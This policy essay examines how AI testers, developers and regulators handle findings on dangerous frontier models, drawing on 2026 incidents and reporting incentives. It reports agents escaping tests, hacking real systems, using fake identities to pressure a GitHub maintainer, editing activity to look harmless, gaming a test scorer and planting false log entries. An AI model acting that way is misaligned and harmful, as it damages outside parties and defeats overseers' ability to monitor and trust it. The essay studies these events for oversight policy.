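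Britain has no general AI law, so it has no obvious regulator to receive findings. AISI is not asking for such a law, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wanted to contribute expertise and was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The EU's AI Office does have powers, and the EU belongs to the same international network of testers as Britain and the US. But AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network as working on the science of evaluation, which is different from passing on findings about a particular model.

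The US government can restrict a model even without an AI regulator. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, which forced the company to suspend access, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). It lifted the controls by the end of the month. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, normally administers such controls. A finding might therefore lead to severe restrictions without having to leave the department, and developers will presumably consider this when they decide how much access to give.

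Access agreements also determine who controls the text of a report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR got better terms for a May 2026 report on four companies. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, the companies saw a draft about a week early and had no right to approve the final version, although it drew on material they had approved. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, partly because a tester that works for several developers could reveal one developer's methods to another. Such agreements are reasonable as long as they leave the tester free to speak to the authorities.

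When access is voluntary, testers have a reason not to publish their findings, because the developer can end that access. Suppose a tester expects to make ten more serious findings about a developer's models, and a frank public report has a 30% chance of ending its access. Publishing one finding would then lose the tester three future ones on average, so waiting looks sensible. But if the developer keeps releasing models, the same reasoning will apply each time, and the tester will never publish anything. Telling the developer privately still does some good, but then the developer alone decides what to do about the danger.

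### AISI's August report

In July 2026, AISI had to decide how to report a finding that embarrassed two developers and AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to complete challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) and left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

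In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code.

Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but the models behaved very differently. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5.

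| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even these shares are hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) replied that Sol had reused a GitHub access token (which works like a password) that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Sol might have done less without the earlier run. The shares also do not apply to the models that customers use, which have their filters on.

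The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. Before publishing its findings, AISI told GitHub about the activity, and GitHub suspended the agent's account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and warned the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It told OpenAI on August 3 and published its findings the next day.

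People who had received malicious files needed to know first, because they could still open them. The developers needed to know soon afterwards, because other testers might have been running the same models with open internet access. Six days was probably too long to wait before telling the developers. OpenAI has since promised to set up clearer processes for incident notification.

AISI did not list a regulator among those it had told. It probably had no duty to tell one, since the reporting laws in the EU and the US states apply to developers.

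AISI acknowledged that nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and that faulty instructions had led some of them to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. It also acknowledged that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

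A tester reporting on its own accident has a motive to blame the model, because that draws attention away from the tester's controls. AISI limited this problem by describing its own mistakes and planning an independent review by METR. But it also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which it could have left for METR to judge.

OpenAI replied on the day of publication, stressing that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. It added that the instructions had named the networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, and that Sol had also made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up did not work. Anthropic said that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely. At the end of the month, Anthropic pointed out in *Improving our alignment and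 security efforts* (2026) that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. It also accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Several journalists reported the test conditions but left them out of the most prominent lines. Shivam (2026) explained that the filters were off and internet access was on, but only below the headline *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Dunton (2026) also described the models as going "rogue" in the introductory line of *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the phrase in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* because it can obscure the human decisions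 behind the incident. By contrast, some commentators wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Press coverage also contained plain errors. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described AISI, a government body, as a testing firm. Eastern Eye wrote that researchers halted the exercise after about an hour, but they halted it about an hour after discovering the activity, which had by then been going on for days.

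AISI could have made the caveats harder to overlook. Its announcement opened with agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and mentioned the internet access and disabled filters only a few lines later. A better opening would have been: "With open internet access and safety filters disabled, AI agents targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. We have found no resulting harm."

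In September, Anthropic kept its next model, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This looks like punishment for frank reporting, but it may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests as a precaution, and AISI had paused its own riskiest ones. AISI was not ready to resume most of its testing until about the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other testers cannot easily tell whether AISI lost access because of the report, and that doubt alone could make them more cautious.

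### Publishing alone, together or under a legal duty

AISI published its August report a week after discovering the activity. A tester that publishes independently can move this fast, and readers know that no developer had a veto. But the tester may lose future access to the developer's models, and it may publish an error that the developer would have spotted. Showing the developer a draft for a few days, without requiring its approval, reduces the risk of errors but not the risk of losing access.

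A joint report by a developer and government testers can draw on training records and internal logs that only the developer has. But both must accept every sentence, so they will often settle on the milder wording, and readers may never learn that the two disagreed. Joint publication suits technical advice, such as how to isolate a test network, better than it suits a judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

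On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published their own analysis of the incident, which was a useful compromise. AISI (2026) described Anthropic's work as independent, although Kumari calls this a joint review. Independence matters because two analyses that agree are stronger evidence if neither side could edit the other's. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even after being told repeatedly that the targets were real people. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original run, and it began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Together, these results suggest that the test conditions alone don't explain the attack, but they were published 87 days after the discovery, far too late for a first warning.

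If testers had a legal duty to send serious findings to a regulator, developers could no longer reward them for being discreet, but could still refuse to give any tester access. The duty would therefore have to come with a legal right to test, or fall on the developer instead. A regulator could require developers to forward every serious finding from an outside tester within a few days and in the tester's own words. British findings would then reach regulators in Brussels or Sacramento without any new British law. Testers would still need the freedom to publish, because forwarding a finding would not guarantee that the regulator acted or that the public heard about it.

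Until such a law exists, testers can ask for some of the same protection in their access agreements:

- The tester may send any finding to named public authorities without the developer's permission.
- The developer sees a draft for seven days and can request the removal of errors, trade secrets and attack details, but the tester decides.
- Both sides agree in writing on internet access and disabled safeguards before a test, and each tells the other about an incident within a day.
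- If the developer withholds a later model, it publishes the reason.

The third term would help prevent misunderstandings like the one over internet access in Irregular's tests. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for those tests.

A developer has a selfish reason to accept these terms, because a clean result is more convincing when the tester was free to publish a bad one. That reason is weakest for a developer that expects a bad result, so the regulator could treat a refusal to sign as some evidence that the developer expects one.

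## Receiving a report, checking it and rewarding candour

Services Australia was slow to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in and to ask for details. A regulator can avoid most such delays by following the same routine for every report. Developers will also use that routine to judge whether their next candid report is likely to get a sensible response.

### From the inbox to a decision

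The routine below is a suggestion, and its deadlines suit an agency with a duty officer.

1. Acknowledge the report. For an incident, a named official confirms within an hour that someone has read it.
2. Decide the same day how urgent it is and who else needs it.
3. Send the sender a standard list of questions.
4. Ask a second technical reader for an independent view.
5. Choose a response and record the reasons.
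6. Tell the sender what the regulator did and why, even if it did nothing.

In the EU, developers must submit serious incident reports and model reports through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. The platform protects their contents, but an official still has to be on duty to read them.

Officials should sort reports by how soon someone must act, because the most alarming report may not be the most urgent. Run 37 needs attention the same day, since the company whose server the model probed may soon delete the logs that would show what happened. The 62% score on the mock network can wait a few days if the launch is three weeks away.

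Every sender should get the same questions, so that no one takes them as an accusation. The best ones cover matters that a polished report tends to leave out:

- What result did you expect before the test?
- Which logs or runs has nobody examined yet?
- Who asked for changes to the draft, and what did they change?
- What will you do if we take no action?
- Who else knows about this?

The second reader should see the results and test conditions but not the developer's name or conclusion. They should write down their own estimate of the danger before seeing the first reader's. Danish councillors read tables more accurately when the labels were neutral, so hiding the developer's name may help here too. In Europe, the second reader could come from the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers.

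Few reports can get this treatment. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). They also have to write guidance, negotiate with companies and read model reports, so the second reading should probably be limited to findings that could lead to a restriction.

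### Responses agreed before the result

If a developer can't predict whether a score of 62% will lead to a phone call or a ban, it has a reason to word its report cautiously. A regulator can remove much of that uncertainty by publishing how it will respond to the results before anyone runs the test. This complements the commitment that Kőszegi recommends to senders.

The table shows a possible ladder for the mock-network test. The regulator uses the upper end of each 95% interval, so a developer can't get a better result by doing only a few runs.

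| Success rate, safeguards off | Success rate, safeguards on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Any | File the report and test the next major version |
| 20–50% | Any | Allow release, but require a test against a defended network within four weeks |
| Above 50% | Below 10% | Allow online release only, once the developer has shown how it prevents theft of the model |
| Above 50% | 10% or more | Delay release until the safeguards pass a new test, with a review every 30 days |
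| Any, if the model also beats a defended network with safeguards on | Any | Allow access only for vetted defenders, with a review every two weeks |

With safeguards off, the developer's model succeeded in 31 of 50 runs, which gives an upper limit of 74%. With safeguards on, it succeeded in 2 of 50, which gives an upper limit of 14%, so the developer can't release it yet. If the developer does another 150 runs with safeguards on and the model succeeds in six, the total is 8 in 200. The success rate is still 4%, but the upper limit falls to about 8% and the developer can release the model online. Developers therefore have a reason to test more under the ladder. A developer that does only ten runs with safeguards off and sees no successes still has an upper limit of 31%, so it can't qualify for the first row.

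Run 37 needs a separate rule because it did not change the score. Whenever a model leaves its test environment, the developer should save the logs, tell the owner of the system the model reached, and stop similar runs until it has closed the gap that let the model out. If the developer reports the event within a day, the regulator should promise not to penalise the report itself.

OpenAI adopted an automatic response of this kind after the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes if monitoring detects a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. This means nobody has to argue for a pause during an incident, when stopping is most disruptive.

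A ladder's drawback is that some cases won't fit it. Suppose developers hold 100 findings that need a response. With full discretion, officials respond well to 95% of the findings they receive, but developers are nervous and report only 70. With a ladder, officials respond well to only 85%, but developers report 90. The ladder then produces about 77 good responses, compared with about 67 under discretion. If developers reported 78 or fewer findings under the ladder, discretion would be the better choice. These numbers are invented. A regulator would need to find out how much a ladder increases reporting by AI developers, which nobody has measured.

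An official should therefore be able to depart from the ladder in either direction, with a written reason and a second signature. If officials depart from it in more than about one case in ten, they should revise the ladder. A regulator that departs from it mainly to punish those who report unwelcome results will soon stop receiving the honest reports the ladder was meant to encourage.

Fixed boundaries also tempt a developer whose model would just cross 50% to keep it below the line by giving it worse tools or less time. The regulator should set a minimum level of elicitation and have an outside tester repeat any result within about ten points of a boundary. It can also make its responses on either side of a boundary similar, so that developers have less reason to avoid crossing it.

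### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office can check a report even if the developer objects. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making one.

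Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if the scientific panel has issued a formal warning. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes access to the model through a programming interface or its source code as the most significant part of this power.

The EU's detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a decision that orders access must set a time limit and can specify the minimum speed and capacity of the connection. Without such a minimum, a developer could provide access too slow for a proper test. Before it had these powers, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June, The Next Web reports.

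A developer can face a fine for how it responds to the Office, even if its model complies with the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading the Office or blocking an evaluation is each "finable on its own".

Whether a fine of up to 3% of turnover deters a false answer depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a developer with €40 billion in turnover could hide a result to avoid a launch delay that would cost it €200 million. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so hiding the result would make financial sense if the chance of discovery were below one in six. A smaller fine raises that threshold, while lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation lower it.

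### The requests of August and October 2026

The AI Office first used these powers within a month of receiving them. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to August 29, but Borak (2026) reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the same total without separating the two groups, so a reader could wrongly conclude that all the companies had to answer questions about dangerous models.

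Some leading developers did not get the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This rewards companies for talking to the regulator early. But the fines described above are for misleading answers to formal requests, so the Office should put its most important questions in formal written requests, even to a cooperative company.

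In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Virkkunen mentioned information requests at a conference in Dublin, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, linked them to the attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations. She listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects of the requests, which closely match the August safety questions. The Commission also asked for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

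In the Commission's latest statement, from early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, went further and wrote that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. Until the Commission opens them, it is accurate to say only that it has asked questions and has not decided whether either company broke the law.

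### Auditors, embedded evaluators and insiders

A regulator needs a second source to discover that an answer is misleading. An outside auditor can compare the report with the developer's own records. Suppose the developer lists 400 test runs and describes 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who checks 30 logs at random has an 80% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and one who checks 60 has a 96% chance. But if the developer has misdescribed only one run, an auditor who checks 30 logs has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

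The auditor also has to find runs missing from the list. This requires a record that the report's writers did not produce, such as bills for computing time or logs of traffic leaving the test network. Each entry in that record should be traceable to a run on the list.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with much the same access as its staff. They could learn about run 37 on the day it happened and hear engineers disagree before anyone has settled on the official wording. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems found weaknesses that a document check would probably have missed. But an evaluator who works with the safety team every day may become reluctant to embarrass it. The evaluator's contract should guarantee that they can contact the regulator directly, and their employer should rotate evaluators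 between companies.

Employees may know about a finding that the company has not shown to any auditor or evaluator. The AI Office runs an anonymous whistleblower tool with a secure inbox, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Officials can use the inbox to ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the tip. These questions matter because a first message such as "look at the May cyber tests" rarely contains enough to act on.

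The Office's general complaints tool is less useful here because it requires complainants to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel to complain that the model's provider failed to report an incident, but they have to give their names and may depend on that provider for their business.

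A regulator can protect a whistleblower by hiding the tip in a routine request. If an employee names one run, the regulator can ask for the logs of that run and 30 others chosen at random. The company then has less reason to suspect that an employee reported it, especially if the regulator makes such requests every few months.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail, so the investigation is a good case for judging what an outside check can achieve.

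OpenAI first planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. After the researchers raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 records of agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

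The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although they knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. More than 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had created deliberately. These were small experiments and easy to spot, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. But a regulator that relies on logs should know that an agent may be able to alter them.

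The team also tested whether OpenAI had given it enough data. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. It estimated from this sample that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Without the two return visits, it would have worked from only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

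OpenAI and the team agreed in advance on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning between July 7 and July 13. The agreement left out whether the safeguards worked, how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding whether to restrict OpenAI's models would need answers to most of these. The chosen week also covered only part of this activity, since agents had used similar message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13.

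The team could not question the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. There was too much material to read by hand, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

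OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A government tester that depends on companies for access faces the same pressure.

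On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, while another pointed out that OpenAI had let METR's team return for more data. Both have a point, since the investigation gave outsiders facts they would otherwise have had to take on OpenAI's word, but OpenAI still decided which facts the team could investigate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike also helped to validate key findings, but METR's team did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

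A regulator could keep the strengths of this arrangement by choosing the questions and dates itself. It could let OpenAI request cuts for trade secrets but decide on each request itself. It could also pay for the analysis and insist on a model from a different developer, so the investigators wouldn't have to rely on a participant's account of the attack.

### Near-misses and GovAI's seven proposals

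Before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI had been obliged to report these signs, someone outside the company might have asked why they kept appearing. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise them as near-misses, which a reporting duty can't guarantee.

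*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations to governments. It notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and that the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents. The second column below applies the recommendations to cases from 2026.

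| GovAI's recommendation | A case it might have helped with |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near-misses | The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The unreleased model that led the attack |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | METR's questions, which needed OpenAI's agreement |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | The Medicare portal, whose operator learned about the agent from OpenAI |
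| Specify which data developers must keep | The gaps in most of the records that METR received |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | California's use of OpenAI's public incident count against it |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | The test-network fault that affected four developers |

The recommendations depend on one another. A duty to report near-misses does little if the developer has deleted the logs, and investigators can't explain an event to other developers if the regulator has no authority to share what they find. But MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents saw a conflict between saving prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the private information in them. NIST plans to issue guidance on logging but has set no deadline.

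METR proposed a similar system shortly before its investigation. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What aviation's experience suggests

The proposed safe harbour, a rule limiting how a candid report may be used against whoever made it, has a well-known precedent in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

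The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, as long as it involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

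The system has collected more than two million reports, which NASA uses to warn about particular hazards. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have also improved, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the reports prevented. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about a hazard may only mean that more pilots have noticed it.

Denmark offers clearer evidence that legal protection affects reporting. After a 2001 law protected aviation staff who reported their mistakes, the country's air traffic control company, Naviair, received 980 reports in a year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. The increase also does not show that flying became safer.

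AI developers differ from pilots in ways that make the system hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects him because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have reported that a frontier model attacked a software platform. Pilots are also usually on the aircraft that their mistakes endanger, whereas most of the harm from an AI incident may fall on people outside the company.

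The closest equivalent to a pilot is probably an engineer or tester at an AI developer. A confidential channel could protect that person from the employer while leaving the company responsible for its conduct. The body that receives the reports should not also impose fines, so a government tester would suit the role better than the AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries, compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. A government could then compel reports of serious events and still learn of small failures that the mandatory definitions don't cover.

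### Does immunity protect negligence?

Suppose a developer leaves its test network open to the internet three times in a year, and each time its agents break into someone else's server. If the developer reports every break-in promptly and receives full immunity, it has little financial reason to fix the network. The server owners may also lose the evidence they need to claim compensation. Prosecutors and victims therefore have good reason to oppose a broad safe harbour.

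Penalising companies equally for reported and unreported mistakes encourages them to stay silent. If the normal penalty is $10 million and the regulator discovers 30% of the incidents that companies hide, a company that hides an incident faces an expected penalty of $3 million, compared with $10 million if it reports the incident.

| Rule | Penalty if the company reports | Average penalty if it hides the incident |
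|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for everyone | $10 million | $3 million |
| Full immunity for reporting | $0 | $3 million |
| 80% discount for reporting | $2 million | $3 million |
| Normal penalty for reporting, five times as much for hiding | $10 million | $15 million |

Hiding a result carries a lower expected penalty than reporting it only under the first rule. Full immunity encourages reporting but removes the penalty for carelessness, and the discount reduces that penalty. The last rule encourages reporting and keeps the full penalty for carelessness. In general, reporting lowers the expected penalty when the penalty after reporting, divided by the penalty for hiding, is less than the chance of discovery.

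The last rule would require California to change the law, because SB 53 caps penalties far too low for it. A company might also avoid the higher penalty by never looking for incidents, since it can't conceal incidents it doesn't know about. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require regular searches of the logs and treat a failure to search as concealment.

Other designs limit the immunity itself. One protects the report but not the conduct it describes. The regulator could not use the company's own account as evidence for a fine, but it could still prove the same facts from server logs or witnesses. This preserves a victim's claim, though the company will probably fear that its report told investigators where to look. Another design, closer to the FAA's, excludes deliberate acts and repeated failures from the same cause. Under it, the developer in the example would be protected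 after the first break-in but liable for the second.

Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They also propose that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company would then risk losing money by staying silent, even if no law set a penalty. Someone would still have to judge good faith, and a large developer might be willing to lose the deposit to keep a result secret.

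GovAI recommends pilots, which seems right given how little evidence there is from the AI sector. A pilot could run for two years, cover only near-misses and incidents without injuries, and leave victims' claims untouched. A good measure of its success would be the share of known incidents that the regulator first heard about from the developer, rather than from a victim, a journalist or an employee. The number of reports would be a worse measure, because it could rise with either candour or carelessness. The regulator should also track how often the same cause recurs, since an increase would suggest that companies were using the protection instead of fixing the problem.
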